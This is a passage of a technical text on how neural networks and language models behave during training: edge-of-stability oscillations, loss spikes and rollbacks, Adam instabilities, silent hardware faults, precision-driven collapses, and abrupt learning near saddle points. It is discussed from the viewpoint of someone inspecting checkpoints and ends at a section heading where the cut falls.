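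| Curvature | Factor per step | Distance after 50 steps, starting from 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 190 | −0.9 | 0.005 |
| 200 | −1 | 1 |
| 210 | −1.1 | 117 |

The minus sign means the weight jumps across the minimum at every step. At a curvature of 210, each jump lands farther from the minimum than the last.

A network has many weights, so the curvature of its loss is a matrix, the Hessian. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j moves. Each eigenvector is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. The largest eigenvalue is the sharpness. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent acts on each eigenvector direction separately, so the weights diverge if the curvature in any one of them is above 2/η.

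The loss of a neural network isn't quadratic, but a result known as the descent lemma gives a similar guarantee. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, state it for a loss whose sharpness is at most ℓ at every setting of the weights. One step of gradient descent then satisfies

L(wₜ₊₁) ≤ L(wₜ) − ½η(2 − ηℓ)‖∇L(wₜ)‖².

If the learning rate η is below 2/ℓ, where ℓ is the maximum sharpness, the loss falls at every step until the gradient is zero. With η = 0.01, ℓ = 100 and a gradient of length 2, the loss falls by at least 0.02 in one step.

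For the lemma to apply to a single step, the sharpness only needs to stay below ℓ on the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. Measuring the sharpness only at the old weights is not enough, because it may rise along that line. The lemma also assumes that the gradient and the loss are computed on the same examples. A step computed from one small batch can raise the loss on the rest of the training data, however small the learning rate.

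### Sharpness rises to the limit

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tested whether training stays within this limit. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient from all the training examples and so avoids the randomness of small batches. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 units and learned to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 images.

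With a learning rate of 2/600, the sharpness rose through almost all of training but stayed below the limit of 600. With a learning rate of 0.01, it reached the limit of 200 partway through. The weights then began to oscillate along the direction of greatest curvature, with each swing larger than the last, as they would on a parabola too steep for the learning rate. At first the swings were too small to affect the loss, which kept falling, but after about 215 steps the loss jumped.

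The swings stopped growing, whereas on a real parabola they would have grown forever. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods, and the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues call the rise in sharpness "progressive sharpening" and the regime that follows the "edge of stability". They found the same pattern in eleven small architectures and in a transformer trained on Wikipedia text. Momentum carries part of each step over into the next. Its standard form, Polyak momentum, raises the sharpness limit, and a variant called Nesterov momentum lowers it. In both cases the sharpness rose to the new limit and levelled off there. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, the sharpness typically dropped at the end of training.

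A developer could choose a learning rate small enough to keep the sharpness below the limit, but training would take many more steps. When Cohen and colleagues trained VGG, a standard image classifier, with steps so small that training was almost continuous, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the limit throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, the same network finished training in 329 steps.

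Lowering the learning rate partway through training shortens the steps but also allows the loss to become more sensitive to them. When Cohen and colleagues cut the rate from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only near the new limit of 300. Anyone who measured the sensitivity before such a cut would have to measure it again afterwards.

Nobody has fully explained progressive sharpening. It is weaker in wider networks, which fits the earlier result that the neural tangent kernel stays fixed in infinitely wide ones. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, found that it doesn't always occur. They trained small image classifiers with ten optimizers and learning rates from 0.0000001 to 1. At the lowest rates, the sharpness ended below its starting value, but the loss also barely fell. Runs at different low rates followed nearly the same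 path when Lee and Lee compared them by learning rate times number of steps, so the runs at the lowest rates had probably covered only the beginning of that path.

### How the swings lower the sharpness

The loss L = ½sx², where s and x are both weights, shows why the swings can stop growing. For a fixed s, the loss is a parabola in x with curvature s. Its slope with respect to s is ½x², which is positive on both sides of the minimum, so a swing in either direction makes gradient descent lower s, and with it the curvature. A quadratic approximation misses this effect, which comes from a cubic term.

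Suppose the learning rate is 0.01, s starts at 210, and x starts at 1. The swings in x grow by about 10% per step at first, and each step lowers s by 0.005x². After about 35 steps, the swings have grown to about 15 and s has fallen to 200. The swings then shrink, and s settles near 189. The loss rises more than 200-fold before falling almost to zero.

Damian and colleagues showed that the same mechanism, which they call self-stabilization, works in general. Let x be the displacement along the direction of greatest curvature, and let y be the amount by which the sharpness S exceeds 2/η. Near the edge of stability,

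xₜ₊₁ ≈ −(1 + ηyₜ)xₜ

yₜ₊₁ ≈ yₜ + η(α − ½βxₜ²).

Here α = −∇L · ∇S measures how strongly descending the loss raises the sharpness, and β = ‖∇S‖² measures how strongly the swings lower it. Training then goes through a cycle:

1. While x is tiny, the sharpness rises by ηα per step.
2. Once the sharpness passes 2/η, y is positive and the swings in x grow.
3. When ½βx² exceeds α, the sharpness starts to fall.
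4. Once the sharpness is below 2/η, the swings shrink and the cycle starts again.

For example, with η = 0.01, α = 100 and β = 20,000, the sharpness rises by 1 per step when there are no swings. A swing of 0.1 stops the rise, and a swing of 0.2 lowers the sharpness by 3 per step.

Damian and colleagues proved that gradient descent stays close to the path of a procedure that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. Their proof assumes that only one direction is at the limit and that the sharpness would otherwise keep rising. In practice, several directions often reach the limit. Self-stabilization explains why training doesn't diverge, but it controls only the sharpness and the size of the swings, so a harmful behaviour could appear while both stay within their usual range.

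### Predicting the average path

With several directions at the limit, the swings can be chaotic, so predicting the exact weights many steps ahead may be impossible. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, instead predict the path around which the weights swing. When one direction is at the limit, this path, the central flow, follows

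dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)], with σ² = 2α/β.

The first term lowers the loss and the second lowers the sharpness. The quantity σ² is the average squared size of the swings, and the formula gives the only value of σ² at which the sharpness stays constant. In the example with α = 100 and β = 20,000, σ² is 0.01, so a typical swing has size 0.1.

The central flow also accounts for the extra loss from the swings. The average loss during training is approximately the loss on the central path plus ½Sσ². With a sharpness S of 200 and a σ² of 0.00005, the swings add 0.005. The loss on the central path never rises, which explains how training makes progress while the measured loss goes up and down.

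The researchers tested this on small versions of six architectures, including a transformer, using CIFAR-10 images and an artificial sorting task. The central flow closely matched the smoothed loss, the size of the swings in each direction, and the path of the weights. It was sometimes less accurate with cross-entropy loss, especially late in training and at larger learning rates. The derivation is informal, and the companion web page, *How does gradient descent work?*, describes a rigorous proof as an important open problem.

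In the experiments, the outputs on individual test images fluctuated erratically under gradient descent, but changed smoothly along the central flow while following the same overall course. Two neighbouring checkpoints could therefore give different answers largely because they lie on opposite sides of an oscillation. Averaging the weights of recent checkpoints would remove much of this difference and show the underlying trend more clearly. But if the developers release a single checkpoint, the inspector still has to test that one, because users will get its answers.

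### Language models trained with Adam

Adam gives each weight its own step size, so the relevant curvature is the preconditioned sharpness, which is the sharpness after rescaling the weights to take those step sizes into account. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the limit as

(2/η) · (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁),

where β₁ is the constant in Adam's running average of the gradient. With the common value of 0.9, this is 38/η. The ordinary sharpness can keep rising while the preconditioned sharpness stays at the limit, so a developer who tracks only one of the two may misjudge how close training is to the edge.

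Computing either quantity for a large language model takes a great deal of computation. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that requires less, the critical sharpness. This is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which a step in the direction of the optimizer's next update would raise the loss, so a rate of 0.004 corresponds to a critical sharpness of 500. Finding that rate usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss. The critical sharpness can be much lower than the sharpness because it measures curvature only along the update, while the sharpness measures curvature in the direction where it is greatest.

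In GPT-style models trained with AdamW, Kalra and colleagues found that the preconditioned sharpness fell while the learning rate was warming up, stayed at the limit while the rate was constant and rose as the rate declined. In public checkpoints of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, they found that the critical sharpness fell quickly at the start of training and then rose for the rest of it. This shows that progressive sharpening also happens in a large, practical run, but not that the model trained at the edge of stability, because the learning rate was declining and the limit was rising the whole time.

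Sharpening can also make a model's predictions more sensitive. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) added random noise to the weights of saved checkpoints from five language models and measured how much the predictions changed. The change grew during training, which the paper attributes to the declining learning rate. Benjamin and colleagues found the opposite trend in their small image classifier, whose outputs changed most per unit of weight movement early in training. The results don't contradict each other, because their classifier was trained differently and they measured real updates instead of random noise. But an inspector can't assume that a late checkpoint is less sensitive than an early one. If the steps become half as long while the outputs become twice as sensitive, each step changes the outputs as much as before.

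### Two ways a quadratic model fails

The most extensive study of the edge of stability in language models so far is Cai, Huang and colleagues' *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026). It covers more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs of models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, the researchers replaced the real loss with a quadratic approximation and compared training on it with real training.

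The quadratic approximation always failed along directions of negative curvature, where the loss bends downwards like the top of a hill. With a curvature of −10 and a learning rate of 0.01, each step on the quadratic model multiplies the displacement by 1.1, which compounds to about 117-fold in 50 steps. Halving the learning rate only slows this growth, because the factor is still above 1. The real weights did not move away exponentially like this. After the warm-up phase, the strongest negative curvature was at most a tenth of the strongest positive curvature. Cai and colleagues call this combination the "edge of convexity".

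The descent lemma still holds when there is negative curvature, because it needs only an upper bound on the curvature. But negative curvature rules out using the gradient and Hessian at one checkpoint to extrapolate over many steps, since the loss in the quadratic model eventually falls without limit, unlike the real network's loss.

To look for the edge of stability separately, Cai and colleagues added just enough curvature to cancel the negative part. They then simulated training on the corrected quadratic model at several learning rates, using the same sequence of batches each time. In one example the simulation remained stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times. The real run was therefore close to the edge. This was common, but it was not universal:

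- After a large enough cut in the learning rate, training left the edge and did not return during the rest of the run. After smaller cuts it sometimes returned.
- Below a certain batch size, which depended on the training data, the simulations after the early phase stayed stable at every learning rate the researchers tried.
- At excessively high learning rates, training went far beyond the edge. With a peak rate of 0.04, the quadratic model could tolerate only about a tenth of the actual rate on average, and the model finished with a higher loss.

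Developers usually lower the learning rate near the end of training, so a final checkpoint may be in the stable regime even if most of the earlier steps were not. An inductive argument that starts from an early checkpoint still has to cover those earlier steps.

### Muon separates the signs of instability

On a parabola with curvature 2/η, a gradient descent step lands on the opposite side of the minimum at the same loss, and the next step exactly reverses it. Chen and colleagues found that in language models trained with Muon, the unchanged loss and the reversed step no longer occur together.

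They trained models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters, mostly using Muon without momentum. For much of training, the average step left the loss nearly unchanged, although the loss on unseen text fell over longer periods. But successive updates did not reverse each other. In the smaller model, the median cosine between them was between −0.03 and −0.05, where −1 means an exact reversal and 0 means a right angle. With momentum, as developers normally use Muon, the median was 0.71, so each update mostly continued in the direction of the one before. Momentum itself causes some of this alignment, because it carries earlier gradients into later updates.

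In the full-batch experiments, much of the movement from one step to the next cancels out. The Muon results are a reason not to count on this in a language model, so someone comparing neighbouring checkpoints can't assume that the next step will undo a difference between them.

Chen and colleagues also doubled the learning rate partway through a run of the 130-million-parameter model. The loss rose at first, but the model finished with a lower loss on unseen text than copies that kept the old rate or halved it. A change that temporarily raises the loss therefore hasn't necessarily damaged the model. Some parts of a model's behaviour also may not be improving while its loss falls.

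### Inputs that the training loss does not cover

The descent lemma can hold even when an output changes a great deal. This happened with the two six-weight networks that were indistinguishable by any test. Both trained on the input (1, 0) with a learning rate of 0.001, but only the skewed network doubled its output on (0, 1). The weight of −1000 that caused the doubling does not affect the training loss, because it multiplies the input's second number, which is 0 in the training example. The two networks therefore have the same sharpness, about 2.4, which is far below the limit of 2,000. In both, the loss fell from 0.5 to about 0.498, consistent with the lemma.

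Sharpness does not limit how far an update can change the output on a particular input, because it describes the average loss on the training data. Rescaling the layers without changing the network's outputs also changes the sharpness.

The edge of stability can affect some training examples more than others. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a small network to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They tracked four groups of 50 images each: typical images, images near the boundary between the classes, images altered to be extremely unusual, and typical images with the wrong label. When the sharpness first reached the limit, they made two copies of the network. One continued at the same learning rate and stayed at the edge, while the other continued at half the rate, which took it away from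 the edge for a while.

Kwag and colleagues compared the copies at equal values of learning rate times number of steps. The copy at the edge learned the unusual and mislabelled images faster but the typical and boundary images more slowly. The extra push that lowers the sharpness helps a group only if the group's gradient points largely along the direction of greatest curvature and doesn't fade as training continues. When the researchers moved the unusual images just as far from the typical ones but in random directions, most of their advantage disappeared. With cross-entropy loss, the gradients of the unusual images faded once the network had learned them, and only the mislabelled images benefited.

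The altered images were artificial, and some had pixel values that no real picture could have. But in the original data, images further from their class average also tended to have gradients closer to the direction of greatest curvature once training reached the edge of stability (the rank correlation was 0.39, compared with −0.11 earlier). The effect weakened as the number of classes grew, so it may be small in a language model, which chooses among many thousands of tokens. Still, the effect is a reason to report results for unusual inputs separately, because a change in the learning rate can improve learning on one group of inputs and slow it on another while the average loss looks normal.

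Kalra and colleagues' search can measure this kind of conflict directly, by finding the learning rate at which an update computed to reduce one loss would raise another. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, they computed updates from mixtures of mathematical text and the general web text used in its original training. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the critical sharpness of the web-text loss was about ten times that of the losses on other tasks. The web-text loss would therefore start to rise at about a tenth of the learning rate at which the others would.

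There was a similar trade-off in longer training runs. Scores on school mathematics improved most with a high learning rate and little web text, but these settings lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Training on a mixture with about 60% web text at a learning rate of 0.00003 improved mathematics scores while maintaining the MMLU score.

An inspector could run the same search with a loss that measures safety, such as one that rises as the model assigns lower probability to the correct refusals to a set of harmful requests. This would show, before the developers take a step, whether the planned update is long enough to make refusals less likely on average. The search would take only a few evaluations of the model, but the inspector would have to repeat it as the update direction changes. It could also miss a request whose refusal becomes much less likely while the average improves.

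## Loss spikes and training collapses

At the edge of stability, the loss rises and falls by small amounts while training makes progress. In large runs, it sometimes jumps much further within a few steps without a change in the learning rate. Most of these loss spikes subside without intervention, but some ruin the model.

### What a spike looks like in the logs

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the training of six open language models and gives an unusually full record of their loss spikes. The largest has 375 billion parameters and took 450,000 pre-training steps. Its developers counted a spike when the loss at a step exceeded the median loss of recent steps by more than five times the typical fluctuation.

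Half of the spikes counted in the first phase of that run lasted four steps or fewer. In one, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step and training continued unaffected. A much worse spike began at step 84,114 and raised the loss from about 0.9 to 5.4. The loss stayed above 2 for 151 steps and had still not fully recovered when that branch of the run ended, 433 steps after the spike began. The run then resumed from step 82,001 and passed step 84,114 without a spike.

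*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, calls these two kinds narrow and wide. Narrow spikes hardly affect a model's performance, but wide ones can push its benchmark results close to random guessing.

The usual response to a loss spike is to restart training from a saved checkpoint. For the largest K2-Horizon model, a program read the loss every 30 minutes and restarted the run if ten consecutive losses were above 0.97 and at least one was above 1.2. The developers saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, and if restarting from the latest one didn't help, they went back to an earlier one. The table lists separate spike counts for the steps that led to the final model and for the branches the developers discarded.

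| Model | Steps | Spikes on the final path | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks of more than 250 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.7 billion parameters | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 |
| 375 billion, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 |

Rollbacks complicate an inductive argument because some checkpoints that an inspector approves may not be ancestors of the final model. If the developers discard the branch containing an approved checkpoint, the argument has to restart from an earlier checkpoint on the final path.

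### Data and weights together

Google's engineers encountered loss spikes in 2022 while training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. *COPUS* (2026) reports roughly 20 spikes in that run. According to *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023), the engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data, and the spike did not return. When they later trained the model on the skipped batches, no spike occurred.

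The spike needed a particular combination of data and training state. The batches alone were not enough, since they did not cause a spike the second time. Skipping them had helped, so the weights and the optimizer's running averages were not enough on their own either.

The K2-Horizon runs support this. The 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models trained on the same batches in the same order, but the smaller one had 509 spikes and the larger one had 105. The smaller model's learning rate was twice as high, which may explain part of the difference. In the largest model, the loss once jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The run restarted repeatedly from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there. After a rollback to step 196,000, training passed that point without a spike. But new spikes soon followed, and the run restarted more than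 forty times from step 200,500 before a rollback to an earlier step got it past them.

In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) tested batch skipping in smaller models. Skipping the batch that triggered a spike and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only postponed the next spike. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss suppressed the visible spikes, but the models learned less well. Unusual data can therefore trigger a spike, but removing it leaves the model just as vulnerable to the next trigger. For the same reason, a batch may do nothing at one checkpoint and cause a large change at another, so an inspector can't classify it as harmless for all of training.

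### When Adam's average lags behind

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, explain how a model can become vulnerable to a loss spike while its loss still looks normal. Adam divides gradients by √v, where v is a running average of squared gradients. With a decay rate β₂ of 0.999, v keeps 99.9% of its value at each step. If the gradients become negligible for 5,000 steps, v falls to 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 0.7%, of its old value, and √v falls to 8%. Adam's update for a small new gradient is then about 12 times as large as it would have been before, at the same learning rate.

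The preconditioned sharpness, which takes Adam's step sizes into account, also rises 12-fold if the ordinary sharpness stays the same. A direction that was at a tenth of the stability limit is then above it. Bai and colleagues divide what follows into five stages:

1. The loss falls steadily.
2. Gradients in some layers shrink, v shrinks with them, and the preconditioned sharpness rises.
3. The preconditioned sharpness passes the stability limit and the gradients start to grow. They are still too small to affect v, which keeps falling and makes the instability worse. The loss spikes.
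4. The gradients become large enough to raise v, which shortens the steps.
5. The preconditioned sharpness falls below the limit and the loss comes down again.

The delay in stage 3 distinguishes a spike from the ordinary oscillations at the edge of stability. In a test with one weight, a quadratic loss and β₂ = 0.99, training crossed the limit at step 782, but v only began to rise at step 845. With β₂ = 0.5 and less momentum, v responded immediately, and the loss only oscillated.

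Suppose a weight's gradient is negligible for 5,000 steps, then returns to its old size and stays there. How large the weight's steps become depends heavily on the decay rate β₂. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, they peak at about 5.4 times the learning rate. With β₂ = 0.95, they peak at about 1.1 times, because each new squared gradient makes up 5% of the average instead of 0.1%.

The researchers also propose a warning measure. Passing the stability limit in one direction doesn't raise the loss immediately, since the loss may still be falling in others. They therefore measure the curvature along the gradient g,

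λ_grad = gᵀĤg / ‖g‖²,

where Ĥ is the Hessian rescaled for Adam's step sizes and momentum. The warning threshold is 2/η. In one small network, the largest curvature in any direction passed the limit at step 179, but the loss spiked only at step 184, when λ_grad passed it too. In a transformer with about 10 million parameters, random batches made the measure noisy, so the researchers took the lowest value from the previous, current and next steps. This matched all seven spikes. However, it needs a value from the step after the one in question, so it is better at confirming a spike than at forecasting one.

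A lower β₂ also made spikes rarer in a language model with 187 million parameters. The proof covers only a single weight on a parabola, and tracking the curvature takes a great deal of compute for models much larger than 200 million parameters. A slow average can't be the whole explanation for large runs, because the K2-Horizon models used β₂ = 0.95 and still had hundreds of spikes.

Molybog and colleagues studied a 546-billion-parameter model at Meta, also trained with β₂ = 0.95, and gave the small constant ε in Adam's formula a larger role in their explanation of spikes. Gradients in some of the model's early layers had shrunk below ε, so the weights there had almost stopped moving. A batch that raises those gradients above ε makes the weights start moving again all at once, which can raise the gradients further and start a chain reaction. The theory doesn't explain why the loss recovers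 from some spikes and not from others. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) still lists the mechanism behind spikes in large runs as an open problem.

### Growing logits and low precision

A transformer's attention layers calculate a score, or logit, for how much each token should draw on every other token. If these scores grow very large, nearly all the attention can go to one token, and a modest change in the scores can switch it to another. *Initialization of Large Language Models via Reparameterization to Mitigate Loss Spikes* (2024) lists several earlier explanations for spikes, including abnormal attention and abnormal gradients in the layer that represents the input tokens. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues controlled the logits in all their experiments by normalizing the queries and keys, but their models still had spikes, so attention logits are not the only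 cause.

Those experiments focused on the output logits, which determine the next token. Adam tends to push the average output logit steadily in one direction. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so in exact arithmetic this drift would be harmless. But in BF16, neighbouring values near 1,000 are 4 apart. Logits of 1,000 and 1,001.5 should make the second token about 4.5 times as likely as the first, but both round to 1,000, so the two tokens become equally likely.

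In models with 28 million parameters, the researchers changed only the precision of the output layer. Models that stored and computed this layer in BF16 failed first. Those that computed in BF16 but kept a 32-bit copy of the weights failed later, and those that used 32 bits throughout the layer remained stable in all five repetitions. This is strong evidence that rounding caused the failures, at least in these models. The researchers provoked the failures with higher learning rates than normal, so they may be rarer in ordinary runs.

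These failures have been called "time bombs" because they appear late and the model doesn't recover. Two models with 404 million parameters had nearly identical losses for most of training, until the one with the higher learning rate began to get steadily worse. The problem could have been detected before it showed in the loss, from the size of the logits or the difference between 16-bit and 32-bit results.

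### Faulty hardware

Silent data corruption is a hardware fault that produces a wrong result without an error message. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) mention that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to such faults, and that Google estimated that one occurred every week or two while it was training Gemini.

The researchers obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and trained the same models on these and on healthy machines. Healthy machines all gave identical results, so any difference had to come from the faults. When the researchers corrected the weights after every step, the faults changed the gradient by at most 5.1% of its length. Without this correction, the weights on the faulty machines drifted away from those on the healthy ones during pre-training, although the losses remained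 nearly identical. Most of the models drifted at similar rates, even though some machines made far more errors than others. The researchers infer that the errors only start the divergence, which training then amplifies.

None of the pre-training runs had a spike, but some fine-tuning runs did. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026), a controlled study of models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters, found that faults during pre-training can also cause short spikes in the loss, the gradient and the attention logits.

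### Collapses in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program built for speed uses the model to generate answers, and another program computes the gradients from them. Both use the same weights, but they round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. This difference biases the gradients unless the developers correct for it.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, tested the effect on 1,460 mathematics problems that a small reasoning model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound training method should bring the model's accuracy on these problems close to 100%. With BF16, accuracy under a standard method peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another before collapsing. With FP16, which also uses 16 bits but represents numbers eight times as finely, accuracy reached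 about 99%. Training in BF16 also remained stable when the model generated its answers in 32 bits, although generation then took nearly three times as long. This stability supports the view that the mismatch caused the collapses.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, dispute that precision is the root cause and report that FP16 did not prevent a collapse in their experiments. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the mismatch grew sharply at around step 300, when accuracy collapsed, but cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept the mismatch down. They suspect that training moves the weights into regions where the model amplifies rounding errors. The two findings are compatible if the number format determines the size of the rounding errors and the weights determine how much the model amplifies them.

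Zhang and colleagues noticed that the average answer grew from around 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 about 200 steps before the collapse, which may be a warning sign. Their upper bound on the gradient error grows with the square of the answer length, so tripling the length raises the bound ninefold. Training became stable when they repeatedly halved the learning rate after such a surge.

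Qi and colleagues found that, before a collapse, one program gave some tokens a probability near 1 while another program, running identical weights, gave them a probability near 0. The same weights can behave very differently in different software, so an inspector needs to test a checkpoint with the software that will run it in use.

### How well the remedies work

The K2-Horizon training runs used gradient clipping with a ceiling of 1.0. For the largest model, clipping took effect on 1.5% of the steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second, but the run still had many spikes. One reason may be that Adam's steps don't shrink with the gradient. Another is that a single ceiling for the whole model can miss a jump in one layer. For example, clipping does nothing if a layer's gradient grows from 0.001 to 0.1 while the total stays at 0.5.

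*AdaGC* caps the gradients of each weight matrix separately, based on their recent size. In tests on three language models, including Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, this eliminated spikes and raised benchmark accuracy by 1.3% to 2.5% compared with a single cap for all matrices. The method doesn't require finding the cause of a spike, which is useful because, according to *AdaGC*, spikes usually result from several factors at once, such as odd data, hardware faults and rounding.

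*SPAM* (2025) proposes a version of Adam that responds to gradient spikes and resets the optimizer's momentum. It gives evidence that gradients usually jump before the loss does. In one run of a 60-million-parameter model, the gradients of several layers jumped at step 196 or 197, and the loss rose at step 198. In the largest K2-Horizon model, the larger the gradient, the more likely a loss spike was within the next ten steps, but gradients from 11 to 100 steps earlier did not measurably help predict one. An engineer would hardly have time to react to such short warnings, so a remedy based on gradients has to act automatically.

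Developers can also limit the attention logits directly. Moonshot AI did this for Kimi K2, a 2025 model with a trillion parameters, by shrinking the query and key weights whenever an attention logit exceeded 100. The company reported no loss spikes in 15.5 trillion tokens of training, but it didn't repeat the full run without the limit, so the result doesn't show how much the limit contributed to the stability. Shrinking those weights also changes what the model computes, so an inspector should count it as part of the update.

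Rewinding undoes the damage from a spike, but it doesn't necessarily make the next one less likely, as the forty restarts from one K2-Horizon checkpoint showed. It works better for intermittent hardware faults, since the error may not recur. Altenbernd and Wiesner found that recomputing only the latest step effectively corrected the faults in their experiments.

### Whether behaviour returns with the loss

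If the loss returns to normal after a spike, developers usually continue training. The K2-Horizon monitor, for example, tracks only the training loss, so it can't detect a lasting change in behaviour that doesn't affect the loss.

Bai and colleagues compared training and test losses around spikes in a transformer that learned a simple task from 1,800 examples, and found four outcomes. After some spikes, both losses kept falling. After others, the test loss improved rapidly, which suggests that the model had been overfitting. In the third outcome, the training loss kept falling normally but the test loss stopped improving. In the worst, neither loss recovered. The same warning sign preceded all four outcomes, so the measure that detects a spike doesn't predict how it will end. The model was tiny, but the third outcome shows that a spike can damage a model even when the training loss recovers.

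Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension test, and compared individual answers. On two faulty machines, the loss spiked partway through and then recovered.

| Training run | Accuracy | Answers that differ from the healthy run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy machine | 90.8% | – |
| Healthy machine, data in another order | 89.5% | 6.7% |
| Faulty machine 4, spike and recovery | 90.3% | 5.6% |
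| Faulty machine 7, spike and recovery | 90.3% | 5.0% |
| Faulty machine 6, spike near the end | 0% | 100% |

The recovered models gave different answers to about one question in twenty, although their accuracy was almost the same. Changing the order of the data had a slightly larger effect, so there is no sign that the spikes did unusual harm. But this evidence comes from one multiple-choice test that included no rare or dangerous requests. The model trained on the machine where the spike came near the end had no time to recover.

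The differences were much larger on MathQA, a set of mathematics questions. The models from the healthy machine and from one of the faulty ones both scored 37.2%, but they disagreed on 35% of the questions. Changing the data order led to 57% disagreement, so even 35% was within the normal variation between runs.

Few comparisons of this kind have been published, and a recovered loss alone does not show that a property checked before a spike still holds after it. Molybog and colleagues describe recovery as the model relearning good features, which may differ from the ones it had before. A direct test would start two copies from a checkpoint saved before the spike. One would train through the spike, and the other would skip the batches that triggered it. Once their losses were equal again, the inspector could compare their answers to the same prompts. A third copy, trained on reordered data,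 would show how much difference to expect without a spike.

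## Large changes that build up between saved checkpoints

A loss spike is visible in the training log, but a network can also change almost completely between two checkpoints while every step stays small and the loss falls smoothly. This can happen with as few as two weights.

### Slow escape from a saddle point

Suppose a network computes f(x) = abx and the correct output is x, so training has to bring the product ab to 1. If the squares of the inputs average 1, the loss is

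L = ½(ab − 1)²,

which has a curvature of 1 as a function of ab. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights to

a + η(1 − ab)b and b + η(1 − ab)a.

Both weights start at 0.001, and the learning rate is 0.01. Equal weights receive equal updates, so a and b stay equal throughout training. Swapping a and b doesn't change the function. In *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025) prove that for very small steps, such a symmetry keeps equal weights equal, whatever the data and the loss.

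Write u for the shared value of the two weights. Each step multiplies u by 1 + η(1 − u²). While u is tiny, this factor is almost exactly 1.01, so u grows by 1% per step and the product p = u² grows by about 2%. As p approaches 1, the factor falls towards 1 and growth stops. The change in p per step is about 2u times the change in u, or 2ηp(1 − p). Treating the steps as continuous gives an S-shaped curve, the logistic function:

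p(k) = 1 / (1 + (1/p₀ − 1)·e^(−2ηk)),

where k is the number of steps and p₀ is the starting product, here one millionth. The table gives the values for the actual steps, which are almost the same.

| Step | Product ab, as a share of its target |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 250 | 0.014% |
| 500 | 2.1% |
| 600 | 13% |
| 700 | 53% |
| 800 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% |

The product goes from 10% to 90% of its target in about 220 steps, although no single step changes either weight by more than 0.004 or the product by more than about 0.005. Someone with checkpoints only at steps 500 and 1,000 would see a network that had learned almost nothing by the first and had finished learning by the second.

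The delay occurs because the network starts near a = b = 0, where the gradient is zero. A network that started exactly there would never learn. This point is a saddle point, because the loss curves downwards if the two weights grow together and upwards if one rises while the other falls. Near it, the gradient is roughly proportional to the distance from the saddle, so a network that starts very close leaves very slowly. A weight that grows by 1% per step needs ln(1,000)/ln(1.01) ≈ 694 steps to get from 0.001 to 1, and the product passes half its target at about that step. Starting at 0.0001 adds 231 steps.

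The product's recent rate of increase is a poor predictor of its later growth. At step 500 it is rising by 0.0004 per step. At that rate it would reach 10% by step 700, but it actually reaches 53%. The loss is also a poor predictor, since it falls only from 0.50 to 0.48 in the first 500 steps. The logarithm of the product rises at a nearly constant rate from the first step, so an inspector who plotted it could predict the transition well in advance, but in a large network it is hard to know which quantity to plot.

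Wider networks have similar slow regions. Zhao and colleagues show that two neurons with identical weights stay identical, so the network can compute only what a narrower one could. Neurons that start nearly identical may take a long time to separate, and the network can appear stuck until they do.

### Three explanations for a sudden change

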